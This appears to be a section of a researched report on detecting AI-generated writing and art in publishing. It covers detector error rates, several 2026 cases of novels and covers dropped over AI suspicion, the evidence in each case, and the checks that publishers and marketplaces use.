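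The share of a detector's flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*], where *p* is the share of manuscripts that AI wrote, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate, the share of human-written manuscripts that it flags.

The 0.01% row is close to the false positive rate large tests have found for Pangram on ordinary English prose, so most of its flags should be right when each manuscript is either wholly human or wholly AI. The 10% row uses roughly the rate at which Originality.ai flagged human fiction in the Epoch test. At that rate, most of the manuscripts a publisher flagged would be human-written.

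The example leaves out a kind of manuscript that publishers also receive, written by a person and polished with AI. A detector may correctly flag the AI-polished text, and the author may still be unfairly accused. If the detector is very accurate, this is probably a bigger danger to honest authors than having wholly human work flagged.

Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false positive. If a suspicious reader tests the 30 chapters of a human-written novel separately, a false-positive rate of 1% gives a 26% chance that at least one chapter is flagged. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is only 0.3%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they may not be, since the chapters share one author's style. If the reader posts only the worst result online, other people can't weigh it against the other 29.

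However, a flag is more trustworthy if there was already good reason to suspect the book, such as a chatbot's reply left in the text, because AI use is common among such books, as in the second row of the table. A reader's dislike of dashes doesn't make a flag more trustworthy.

A detector's average error rate doesn't show whether it is right about a particular text. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client and heard that several detectors had flagged it. She says she wrote it all herself. Agreement among detectors is weaker evidence if they were trained on similar texts, because they might all misclassify the same unusual piece of human writing.

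To limit false accusations, Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution set a maximum false-positive rate before choosing a detector. It would then adjust each detector's cut-off to stay below that rate and compare how much AI text each one misses. With a maximum of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector in their study that still caught nearly all the AI text. They also want regular public audits, because they expect detectors, AI models and the software that disguises AI writing to keep improving in response to one another. The Guild advises publishers never to cancel a contract on the basis of a detector's score alone.

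### Pictures

Image detectors are a newer part of this business. *Introducing Pangram Image 1.0* (Kasahara, 2026) announced Pangram's detector for AI pictures and video on 4 November 2026, although the company's paid plans had already included image scanning. A good score on photographs wouldn't show that such a detector works on book covers or game art. A camera leaves traces in a photograph that a digital painting lacks, so a detector that treats their absence as a sign of AI could wrongly flag human illustrators' work.

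Covers can also mix AI-generated and hand-painted parts, and a single score for the whole picture can't show which parts are AI-generated. A convincing test for publishers would use illustrations of known origin, including retouched ones, at the small sizes shoppers see in an online store.

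## What happened to novels suspected of being written with AI?

In 2026, four novels lost a publisher, an agent or a place on a prize list after people suspected that AI had written them. All four authors denied writing with AI. The public evidence against them is much stronger in some cases than in others.

| Novel and author | Who raised the suspicion | Evidence made public | Who dropped the book |
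|---|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl*, Mia Ballard | Readers, then The New York Times | Its prose, a detector score, and Ballard's statement that an editor used AI | Hachette, in March |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, Jerry Falade | An editor | Only his agents' statement that his account had changed | His agents, in July |
| *C'était ça ou mourir*, Thélyson Orélien | An anonymous account on X | Detector results, then his publisher's report of AI traces in the novel's files | The Goncourt jury in September, two publishers by mid-November |
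| *Wild Horse Country*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens | A British publisher | A detector result, reported without a score | Her agent, in November |

### *Shy Girl*

Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a desperate young woman whom a man forces to live as his pet, in February 2025. Cavender reports in *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* that it averaged 3.51 out of 5 across more than 4,900 ratings on the review site Goodreads, but that some reviewers wrote that they were sure AI had helped write it. In January 2026, a Reddit post asking whether ChatGPT wrote the book drew more than 300 comments. A YouTube review of nearly three hours, whose title called the book "ai slop", had 1.2 million views by March.

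Hachette's British arm had published the novel in November 2025, and Orbit planned an American edition for April. On 19 March Hachette told The New York Times that it would cancel the American edition and discontinue the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies.

Accounts differ on what prompted the decision. Publishers Weekly reported that Hachette pulled the book shortly after The New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use. *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports that, according to Hachette, Orbit had decided before the article came out. These accounts could both be true if Orbit decided after the Times approached Hachette but before it published the article. Hachette told the Times that it had reviewed the text at length, but a novelist's Counter Craft post, *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, called it unclear how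 anyone had established that the book contained AI text. In its published statement, Hachette spoke only of protecting original creative expression.

Much of the public evidence is about style. Cavender quotes a passage that calls the frills on the heroine's socks "a whisper of innocence" and doubts that any person thinks of socks that way, though a human horror writer easily might. Pangram's 78% score is better evidence because the detector rarely flags prose written without AI, but it can't show who used the AI.

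Ballard told The New York Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used AI without her knowledge. Counter Craft describes a YouTube comment, apparently by Ballard, in which she wrote that this person had "changed a lot of the wording" and that she hadn't had time to check the changes. If that is right, the dispute is over how much of the book is AI-generated, who put that text there and what Ballard knew, and a detector score doesn't help much with any of these questions.

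She declined to give the Times more detail about the editing because she was pursuing legal action. She said her mental health was at an all-time low and her "name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do". She also deleted her social media accounts.

Commentators disagree about whether Hachette treated her fairly. Thad McIlroy, an industry consultant, wrote that it threw her "under the bus" without giving her a chance to defend herself. Counter Craft compares the case to ordinary plagiarism, because an author who signs a contract saying she is the sole author is responsible for any edits she accepts. That seems right about the contract, but accepting a bad edit without reading it is less serious than having a chatbot write the novel.

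### *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

In July 2026 fourteen publishers competed for a crime novel by Falade, a Nigerian graduate student at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won with a two-book offer, but his agents at Europa Content withdrew the novel on 29 July.

Falade's agents told publishers in an email that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion", but they didn't say that AI had written the novel (Katsha, 2026, *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*). They had trusted Falade's assurance that he hadn't used AI in the writing or editing, and could no longer substantiate it. According to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*, they went back to him after an acquiring editor raised questions, and aspects of his story changed. In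 Arts Lounge NYC's *Artificial Intelligence Allegations a Modern Gatekeeping* (2026), his agent Marc Gerald still called the book "genius", however it was drafted.

The agents' public remarks don't explain how Falade's story changed. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had used AI for research but not to write the book. He may have first told his agents that he hadn't used AI at all and later mentioned the research, in which case his story would have changed even if he had written every word himself. If he admitted to using AI for more than research, the agents had a much better reason to withdraw.

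The agents say they vetted the manuscript with Falade for AI use, but he says nobody asked him about AI and that he never agreed to have the book run through a detector. Dated emails could probably settle this. Falade says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages documenting the book's development, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026).

Press reports disagree on several basic facts:

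- **The money.** Katsha, following The Guardian, gives more than $2 million and SmarterArticles gives $2.4 million. Plagiarism Today found reports as high as $4 million.
- **The contract.** Plagiarism Today describes a signed deal, and Katsha only an offer.
- **Who ended it.** Most accounts agree that the agents withdrew the book. OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026) has Minotaur cancelling the contract, but this is an AI-generated summary that also misspells Falade's name.
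- **The role of detectors.** The same summary blames AI detectors for the first suspicion. Arts Lounge NYC mentions only an editor's suggestion that someone use them. KWBU's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that an editor accused Falade of using AI to write portions of the book.
- **The author.** SmarterArticles and allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026) call him a chemistry student. His university profile, SMU's *Jerry Falade*, describes research on Black masculinity in literature and lists six earlier books under a pen name, so this was a debut only under his own name.

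Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents pulled the book themselves, since a normal 15% commission would have been worth at least $300,000. Giving up that money is good evidence that the agents had serious doubts, but much weaker evidence that AI wrote the book. Agents also sell their other clients' books to the same publishers, so an agency that vouched for a manuscript and turned out to be wrong could lose more than one commission.

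Falade also lost his agents and, for the time being, a possible film sale. According to Film Stories' *The book deal*, he says the agency dropped him "within six hours" of the rumours starting. He has hired a lawyer and still intends to publish the novel.

### *C'était ça ou mourir*

Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, published his debut novel with Éditions du Boréal in Quebec. Its title means roughly "It was that or die". The novel won a prize for best novel from the French bookshop chain Fnac and was one of sixteen books on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award.

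In September 2026 an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude", roughly "expose your Claude", accused Orélien of having AI write almost all of his novel *C'était ça ou mourir*. The text was then analysed with Pangram, an AI detector. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Pangram's maker had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that such a result is statistical and carries some uncertainty. Orélien rejected the accusation, and Boréal suspended its promotion of the novel in Canada.

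On 25 September the Académie Goncourt, which awards the prize, removed the book from its list and said it was in all likelihood "very largely" the product of AI. Its president, Philippe Claudel, explained in an October radio interview that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector one used, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because detectors can make the same mistakes, and most tests of how often they flag human work have used English prose.

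Claudel also cited revelations of plagiarism. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, describes older, documented plagiarism in several of Orélien's texts and complains that Orélien's critics confused it with the AI accusation. A writer who plagiarized may deserve less trust when he denies using AI, but the plagiarism doesn't show how he wrote this novel. A jury could also reasonably have dropped him for plagiarism alone.

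Boréal waited longer, announcing on 21 October that it had found traces of AI use in the metadata of the novel's files, according to *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (Fabris, 2026). Metadata is information that software stores in a file, such as which program created it and when. Such traces are stronger evidence than a detector score because they come from the process of making the book, while a detector score is based only on the finished prose. But they may not show how much of the novel AI wrote, since rewriting a single page with a chatbot might also leave a trace.

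Boréal ended its collaboration with Orélien for good, according to Chauvin's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026). By 19 October, Orélien had stopped gathering evidence that he wrote the book without AI, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), which cites confirmation from Boréal. He may have had no such evidence, or he may have given up on persuading anyone. *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled an edition planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed use of generative AI. These last two reports come from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software.

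### *Wild Horse Country*

Mertens's first novel is a love story set at a mustang sanctuary in Nevada. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, had already agreed deals for it in several countries. O'Keefe wrote a letter to colleagues about the book. Jeff Sneider, who writes an entertainment newsletter, published the letter, and Schmidt reprinted it on Substack.

O'Keefe had been unusually careful. She asked Mertens about AI before signing her, and the agency's contract allows clients to use it only for background research. Mertens showed her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe also ran parts of the novel through Grammarly's and Winston's AI detectors, and both classified them as human-written.

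At nine one morning in November, O'Keefe learned that a British publisher had run the book through Pangram, which indicated AI-generated text. The same day, she stopped representing Mertens, suspended every deal still under negotiation and promised to unwind those already agreed. She said the question of AI use was unresolved and that she had acted "out of an abundance of caution".

Mertens admits using Grammarly's tools for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denies that a language model wrote any of her prose. She has since said publicly that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the book herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

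Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the book if two other detectors didn't. O'Keefe tested only portions of the book, so any AI text could be in the rest. Detectors also differ in how much AI text they miss, and the Authors Guild's test of Grammarly's detector didn't measure how much it misses.

O'Keefe's letter gives neither Pangram's score nor the passages it flagged, so outsiders can't tell whether the novel was AI-generated or heavily corrected. A mistake is unlikely if Pangram labelled chapter after chapter as fully AI-generated, but correction software might explain a few passages labelled as lightly or moderately assisted.

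The losses may be large. One of Sneider's sources expected the American rights to sell for "a ton" of money. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) lists a two-book deal with the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy among the losses. It also reports that Mertens is taking legal advice.

### A prizewinner whose drafts cleared him

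Drafts and notes did help another accused writer, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. In May 2026 he won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", which the magazine Granta published. The researcher Nabeel Qureshi soon pointed to passages he considered typical of ChatGPT, according to Scroll.in. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, posted that the story appeared to be "100% AI generated".

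Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) found that much of the case against Nazir concerned dashes and "not this, but that" sentences. It counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or roughly 8 per 1,000, which is well within the range Freeburg found in published essays by people. Critics also ran the story through Pangram, and Granta asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Nazir insisted the story was his own. He told The Observer that chronic illness prevents him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates his work and edits it very little at a keyboard.

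The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first stood by its writers' assurances. Its director-general explained that it wouldn't put unpublished fiction through AI checkers because of concerns about consent and ownership (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). In a month-long review, its staff then interviewed all five regional winners about how they worked, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On 22 June the Foundation announced that AI had not been used to write the winning stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*).

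This inquiry was fuller than any the novelists are known to have received, although the Foundation was judging its own prize and had an interest in finding nothing wrong. Even so, Granta, which had hosted the winning stories for more than a decade, has withdrawn from the partnership, according to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026).

### Does suspicion fall hardest on Black writers?

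Falade thinks he was scrutinized partly because of his race. He told The Guardian that three Black authors had won major deals in 2026 and then had them cancelled or disrupted over suspicions of AI use. He sees a "troubling assumption" that when a Black writer's work attracts attention, it can't be the writer's own. He added that white writers who openly use AI are "still doing fine".

Arts Lounge NYC reports that he named Ballard and H.M. Wolfe, who wrote the romance *Daggermouth*, as the other two. Katsha writes that he named nobody, but discusses the same two cases. According to Katsha, The Atlantic reported that *Daggermouth* contained "substantial AI text". Wolfe denies using AI, and her lawyer sent the magazine a statement from her saying that AI doesn't belong in the writing process. Arts Lounge NYC adds that Wolfe also lost her deal.

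Kalache connects the Orélien affair to a history of people being too quick to suspect Black intelligence of fraud. Arts Lounge NYC describes how critics treated the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, including one who attributed *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* to his reading of foreign folk tales. Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers Now Human Writers Are on Trial* expresses concern that polished prose now counts against a writer, but accepts that publishers may investigate possible misrepresentation.

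Europa Content gave a different explanation, saying that Falade's account had changed and that it needed "total faith" in an author. The comparison with white writers is also imperfect, because those writers are open about using AI, while publishers suspect Falade and the others of concealing it. Counter Craft points out that publishers have knowingly released books written partly or wholly with AI when the authors disclosed it.

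But this doesn't answer the main charge, which is about whom people choose to suspect. Chakrabarty and colleagues classed a fifth of the self-published genre novels they sampled as containing substantial AI text, and most of those novelists have presumably never been publicly accused. Critics could therefore single out Black writers unfairly even if every accusation they made were correct. However, three cases can't establish a pattern, especially among authors whose large deals or online popularity would have attracted scrutiny anyway. Testing this properly would require data on which manuscripts agents and publishers checked, including those they cleared, and who wrote them.

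### Who acted, and how fast

Readers complained about *Shy Girl* for about a year but could do nothing except leave bad reviews. Hachette acted in the same week that a reporter who had been asking questions published an article. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that publishers' limits on AI tend to reflect the market more than pure ethical principle, and that Hachette became concerned only once readers and reviewers pushed back. McIlroy doubts that everyone connected with the book at Hachette had missed the online discussion, since online interest is the main reason for a publisher to acquire a self-published book.

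Agents acted fastest. O'Keefe took a day and Falade's agents, by his account, took six hours. Neither waited for proof that AI had written the book, because an agent has to be able to assure a publisher that it didn't. This caution mostly hurts the author, since an agency can find another client more easily than a publicly accused writer can find another agency.

Boréal and the Commonwealth Foundation each took about a month to look at how the work had been made, and they reached opposite conclusions. The extra time was worthwhile because, if they had acted on detector results alone, Boréal would have had much weaker grounds for dropping Orélien, and Nazir would have lost his prize.

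Reporters also affected the outcome. The New York Times brought its evidence to Hachette before publishing. Sneider kept Falade anonymous in his first report, although larger outlets soon named him. In his report on *Wild Horse Country*, Sneider sought comment, got no reply and published the agent's letter, which named Mertens. The accusation was already public when she denied it in The Bookseller.

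### Why professional readers hadn't objected

Falade and Mertens may have written their books exactly as they say. If so, the agents and editors who admired the books were right, and there was no AI writing for them to notice.

*Shy Girl* is easier to explain, because it may have had very little editing at Hachette. According to Counter Craft, American publishers seldom do much to a book already on sale, since they want to take over the sales before readers lose interest, and Hachette's British arm probably did little more than correct typos. Publishers Weekly's review opened by calling the novel "lackluster", with little new to add to feminist horror. But a reviewer has no particular reason to suspect AI when a book is weak, because people also write a lot of weak horror.

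Professionals also rely on one another's checks. A publisher trusts the agent, the agent trusts the author's answer, and a prize jury trusts the publisher. Fourteen bids for one manuscript can therefore look like fourteen independent judgments of its origin when all the bidders relied on the same assurance. In *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026), Alana Wilcox, editorial director of the Canadian publisher Coach House Books, says her company asks writers to be open about AI-generated material because she doesn't consider the available detection tools reliable.

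In the experiments that Chen and colleagues analysed, people were more likely to believe a human had made a picture or poem if they liked it. Editors and judges mostly choose manuscripts they love, so they may be least suspicious of those manuscripts.

Literary fashion may also have played a part in the prize case, in which at least seven people read each winning story. The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted by Global Voices, argues that the judges praised Nazir's story in stock terms such as "richly evocative" without engaging with its sentences. She thinks the literary world so firmly expects postcolonial fiction to have a dense atmosphere and scenes of poverty and endurance that a language model can produce a convincing version. A person who has read many prizewinning stories can follow the same formula, so a judge who rewards it will have trouble telling human writing from AI writing.

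## How do publishers and fans check illustrations and covers?

On 20 November 2026 Tor Publishing Group announced that it was withdrawing the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, a forthcoming novel by Ilona Andrews, the joint pen name of a married couple. Readers had voiced doubts when the picture first appeared, and Instagram comments from two artists, Markova and Zakuga Art, alerted the couple. They asked Tor for proof that a person had made the cover. Tor replied that generative AI had been used in the picture without the publisher or the authors knowing, in a statement reprinted in Andrews' *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover* (2026).

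Tor didn't say how it found out, how much of the picture is AI-generated or whether the artist admitted it. But a publisher has little reason to announce something so embarrassing unless it is sure, so the announcement is better evidence than most accusations have. The couple didn't name the artist and asked readers not to attack that person online.

### Clauses that nobody checks

The couple's contract with Tor barred AI, and so did Tor's contracts with its artists, but both bans depended on one artist's honesty. A no-AI clause, like the warranty in an author's contract, gives a publisher no way to detect a lie. In this case, people outside Tor noticed the problem.

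Tor did some checking, and its art department received a sketch that looked to the authors like any other cover sketch. The authors commission a lot of art themselves, and had relied on asking for sketches and seeing whether the artist could make revisions. They now plan to request project files for everything they commission, even from artists they know, which they call "so insulting to the artists".

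Often the only public evidence is the artist's word. In November 2025 people accused the illustrator of Penguin Random House's new edition of *A Feast for Crows* of using AI. Raya Golden, who approves licensed art for the book's author, George R.R. Martin, replied in *FFC art accusations* (2025) that there was no AI "to our knowledge and as presented by the artist". The illustrator, who works digitally, had unequivocally denied using it. Golden's statement may well be true, but Tor could have honestly said the same about its own cover a few weeks before withdrawing it.

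### *Feybound*

Paizo publishes the tabletop role-playing game Pathfinder. On 10 November 2026, six days after its rulebook *Feybound* came out, a Reddit user alleged that seven small pictures of rooms and buildings on pages 6 and 7 were AI-generated. The user explicitly excluded two nature drawings on those pages from the allegation.

Girdwood (2026), in *Pathfinder publisher Paizo defends Feybound artist against Reddit AI accusations*, lists the Reddit post's objections. An observatory had unevenly spaced pillars, and a gold line above a ballroom staircase seemed to be half railing and half carpet. Horses were squashed together beside a fence that shifted position. In the banquet hall, chairs lacked legs and pieces of furniture merged.

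Paizo replied that its contracts clearly exclude AI, that the artist denied using it, and that the art director supported the artist, who had done a lot of work for the company. A staff member had already said on Paizo's forum that the oddities came from "squishing the layers together in layout".

Carter (2026), in *We are unprepared to contend with AI in tabletop*, showed the pictures to three graphic designers, who thought that most of the supposed proof had innocent explanations. Someone might have enlarged a small image too far, flattened its layers badly, or painted in a hurry. Flattening could explain only some of the details. The designers also said the artist might have used Photoshop's neural filters or generative fill, which can add AI-generated patches to a painting. If so, the fans would be partly right even though a person had painted nearly everything.

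It isn't clear how thoroughly Paizo checked. Girdwood writes that the company reviewed the files, but the statement he quotes mentions only a discussion with the artist and includes no sketches or layered files. Paizo hasn't named the artist, so readers can't compare the pictures with the artist's other work. Girdwood thinks Paizo was right to withhold the name, because an accusation against a freelancer stays in search results long after a publisher has cleared the artist.

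The art director also told Carter that Paizo had previously "caught artists using AI and responded appropriately". This is some reason to trust the art director's ability to spot AI art. It also means that Paizo's contracts, which have required human-made work since 2023, didn't stop every artist.

Nobody outside Paizo can tell from the public evidence whether the pictures contain AI-generated material. The merged chairs are a reason to ask for the working files, but not to assume the artist used AI, given the artist's denial and long record.

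### Wizards of the Coast and Ben Moran

An illustrator's long record with a publisher does not prove that their work is made without AI. In August 2023, fans questioned an illustration of an axe-wielding giant in a forthcoming Dungeons & Dragons book from Wizards of the Coast, a Hasbro company. *D&D fans turned off by A.I.-generated art* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the illustrator had worked with Wizards for almost ten years, and that the company learned only then that he had used AI. He had used it to "polish" several illustrations, according to GeekWire. Wizards changed its guidelines to forbid this.

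In December, fans accused the Chilean illustrator Nestor Ossandón of using AI because the dwarf in one of his paintings seemed to have no left arm. Ossandón replied that he doesn't use AI and that the image was "completely painted", as quoted in Bell of Lost Souls' *RPG Companies Big and Small Take a Stand Against AI Art*. Wizards checked with him and backed him. EN World's *WotC Updates D&D's AI Policy After YouTuber's False Accusations* traces the accusation to a widely watched video, since deleted, whose maker had relied on "something feeling off".

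A few weeks later, in January 2024, fans noticed warped numbers on a pressure gauge in a Wizards advertisement for Magic cards. The company insisted that "This art was created by humans and not AI", according to PC Gamer's *Wizards of the Coast reverses course, admits to using AI*. Within days it admitted that the picture contained AI components. GeekWire reported that the company blamed an outside vendor and the AI features now built into programs such as Photoshop.

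Fans were right about the giant and the gauge, and apparently wrong about the dwarf, although they had pointed to the same sort of visual mistake each time. They also accused other artists on the 2024 D&D rulebooks of using AI. Creative Bloq's *This artist shouldn’t have to prove that her Dungeons and Dragons art* defended Katerina Ladon, who said the "witch hunt" was making her sick. Rascal News' *Dungeons & Dragons’ new art direction isn’t AI generated but almost worse* rejected the same accusation against Svetlin Velinov and Wylie Beckert but found the new art boring.

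The best-known case of an artist nobody would listen to dates from December 2022. Ben Moran, a digital illustrator in Vietnam, posted *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members. Moderators removed it and banned Moran for breaking their rule against AI art. Artnet News describes the picture as a commissioned book cover. Moran had reworked a colleague's draft in Photoshop, and the picture took about a month.

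According to Vice, Moran offered the moderators "the process or the PSD file" (the layered Photoshop document). One moderator answered that even if Moran had painted it, "it's so obviously an A.I.-prompted design that it doesn't matter". The moderator advised Moran to find another style and blocked Moran from replying for 30 days. When the exchange spread online, the moderators temporarily shut the forum and refused to reverse the ban, on the grounds that doing so would let trolls run the community.

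Moran's file might have settled the matter, or at least narrowed it. The moderators refused to look at it, so they ended up enforcing a rule about how people make pictures by judging appearance alone. Image generators had learned that glossy fantasy style from artists who painted in it, so this approach was bound to catch some of those artists.

### What an art director can ask for

Image detectors are still unreliable for book covers and game art, so an art director who suspects a picture is AI-generated has to ask how the artist made it.

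**Sketches** show the idea developing. They are most useful if the artist sends several different versions before the finished picture, and the art director then asks for changes and watches how the artist handles them. But an image generator can produce a rough pencil sketch as easily as a polished painting, and an artist can draw a sketch afterwards by copying the finished picture. Revisions are a weaker test than they used to be, because current generators can change a pose or a costume on request without altering the rest of the picture.

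**Layered files** from painting software keep parts of a picture on separate transparent sheets, so the artist can change the figure, the sky behind it or the light on both without altering the rest. Someone who opens the file can hide the figure and may find rough lines, limbs the artist abandoned or a half-painted wall underneath. An image generator normally produces one flat image. If a layered file contains only finished pieces with a few adjustments on top, the art director should ask where those pieces came from.

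A cover contest in 2023 showed how easily a layered Photoshop file can mislead people. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran it alongside his competition for self-published novels, and barred covers made wholly or partly with AI. Artists on Twitter disputed the winner. In *AI or not AI?*, Lawrence (2023) reports that the cover's artist denied using AI and sent sketches, photographs, an explanation and a Photoshop file with many layers. Lawrence showed this material to the judges and to a Facebook group of 2,500 members. Those who responded overwhelmingly found it convincing, and nobody was sure that the cover was AI-generated.

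Illustrators who saw the same files disagreed. One commenter on Lawrence's post thought the sketches looked as if someone had drawn them afterwards, and pointed out that neither the main figure nor the lighting had its own layers. File 770 reports that the artist Rue Sparks wrote a 24-post analysis arguing that the files couldn't have been made in the way described. By the next morning Lawrence had concluded that the cover was at least partly AI-generated. He disqualified it and ended the contest permanently. Two other novelists who had hired the cover's artist said they too had received an AI-generated cover, against their explicit wishes, and they raised money for a replacement.

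Layers prove little to someone who doesn't paint. The judges had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. Professional artists were only a little better than other people at judging finished pictures in the Astral Codex Ten test, but a working file gives them far more evidence. A publisher that requests project files, as the Andrews couple now intend to, needs an illustrator to examine them. It should also allow for painters who work on a single layer or merge layers as they go, since a flat file from one of them isn't evidence either way.

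**Recordings** are harder to fake. Several drawing programs can save a time-lapse of every stroke, in which a painting grows gradually from a blank canvas, while an imported picture appears all at once. But an artist who didn't turn on the recording can't produce a real one later. A recording also shows only the canvas, so it would miss an artist copying an AI image from a second screen, and software can now generate a plausible time-lapse from a finished picture. Watching the artist draw on a video call avoids the problem of generated time-lapses, but it makes professionals prove their skill after they have already done the job.

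None of these checks can prove that AI played no part, since an artist might have asked a chatbot for the composition and then painted it by hand. But they can make it unlikely that a generator produced the picture itself, which is what most of these contracts cover. Content credentials, which are signed records of a file's history, could eventually provide some of the same evidence.

Staff can also spot suspect images by eye. Bell of Lost Souls reported that the person laying out Nightfall Games' *Terminator 2* role-playing game noticed one picture that looked "suspiciously AI-like", and that the company removed it before release.

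### Covers built from stock images

For many covers, a designer licenses pictures from a stock library and combines them, so there is no commissioned artist to ask for sketches.

In 2023 Bloomsbury's designers put a wolf from Adobe Stock on the British paperback of Sarah J. Maas's *House of Earth and Blood*. The publisher told Locus that it hadn't known the wolf was AI-generated when it licensed the picture (*Bloomsbury AI Controversy*, 2023). Tor's romance imprint Bramble had a similar problem in 2024 with *Gothikana*. An influencer traced its cover to two Adobe Stock images that had "Generative AI" in their titles, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). If the images had those titles when the designer licensed them, reading the titles would have been enough to identify them as AI-generated.

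The science fiction magazine *Lightspeed* was more careful. It left Adobe Stock for Shutterstock because Shutterstock already had a filter for AI images. But such a filter removes only pictures that somebody has identified as AI, and *Lightspeed* still licensed a cover that its publisher later felt "pretty confident" was AI-generated. The magazine apologised to readers in a *Publisher's Note*.

An honest seller may not have to label every use of AI. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, as updated in June 2026, require a label on any image created with generative AI. An image only edited with AI in Photoshop or Illustrator needs a label if the AI added or changed the main subject. A seller who uses AI to extend the background or remove a distracting passer-by doesn't have to label the result. A publisher with a strict no-AI rule could therefore filter out every labelled image and still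 print a photograph with a partly AI-generated background.

### What the marketplaces allow

Getty Images refuses files created or modified with a generative model, though it accepts limited retouching with AI tools. Etsy's *Creativity Standards* allow digital art made with new technologies, and according to Shibu's *Did AI Make That?*, sellers must tag each item to show how much a person contributed. Thacker (2025) compared sites that sell materials to other artists, such as 3D models and textures, and found that their rules on AI differ.

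| Marketplace | AI-generated work | How the rule is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | Allowed with a label | Sellers tick a box, and Adobe may remove files or close accounts |
| Getty Images and iStock | Banned | Reportedly by users' reports when the ban began in 2022 |
| Etsy | Allowed, with a tag for how the seller made the item | Automatic controls, staff and users' reports |
| Cubebrush | Banned | Staff reject applicants and hide products by hand |
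| Flipped Normals | Banned, even if free | The site removes it |
| Fab and ArtStation Marketplace | Allowed | – |

The lower half of the table matters to publishers because an illustrator may buy a model or texture there and paint over it.

Most of this enforcement depends on sellers telling the truth or on strangers complaining. Creative Bloq reported that Getty was relying on users to report suspect images while it worked on a way to flag them automatically. When the British consumer group Which? investigated mass-produced goods sold as handmade on Etsy, Etsy responded by describing its controls (*Etsy sellers duping buyers with 'handmade' items*). Those goods had got past the same controls, even though a factory-made shelf is easier to trace than an AI-generated print, because the same photograph of the shelf appears on another site.

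Cubebrush has the most hands-on method: its staff review an applicant's whole portfolio before letting them open a shop. The company credits this with keeping out most AI work, but some established sellers later began uploading it anyway. An initial portfolio check can't catch an artist who starts using AI later, which also happened to Wizards.

ArtStation, a large site where professional illustrators show their portfolios, admitted in September 2026 that its "CreatedWithAI" label and filters hadn't stopped generated images from overwhelming the pages where people discover new work, according to 80 Level. ArtStation announced that it would block AI companies from collecting its artists' pictures by default, which protects the artists but doesn't help visitors tell human work from generated images.

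A site's stance on AI art may also affect how active its creators are. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* studied two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. The platforms' decisions weren't random, so other changes at the time may have contributed, but the result gives a marketplace a commercial reason to ban AI art even if it can't fully enforce the ban.

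### Conventions and prizes

San Diego Comic-Con used to allow AI images in its art show if the exhibitor marked them as AI and didn't sell them. The show's coordinator alone decided doubtful cases. In January 2026 artists including Tiana Oreglia and Karla Ortiz protested, and within 24 hours the organisers banned anything made "either partially or wholly" with AI.

The organiser Glen Wooten told Oreglia that the old ban on sales was meant to discourage AI entries, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. The new rule is clearer about what the convention wants but harder to apply. Exhibitors had some reason to label AI work under the old rule, because they could display it if they did. Now that labelled work is rejected, someone has to recognise a partly AI-generated print by eye.

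Conventions can at least act on the spot. In September 2025, Dragon Con in Atlanta called the police to escort a vendor of AI art from the building. But Oreglia has seen more AI art at conventions lately, including in the dealers' hall of one in San Francisco that, as far as she knew, didn't ban it.

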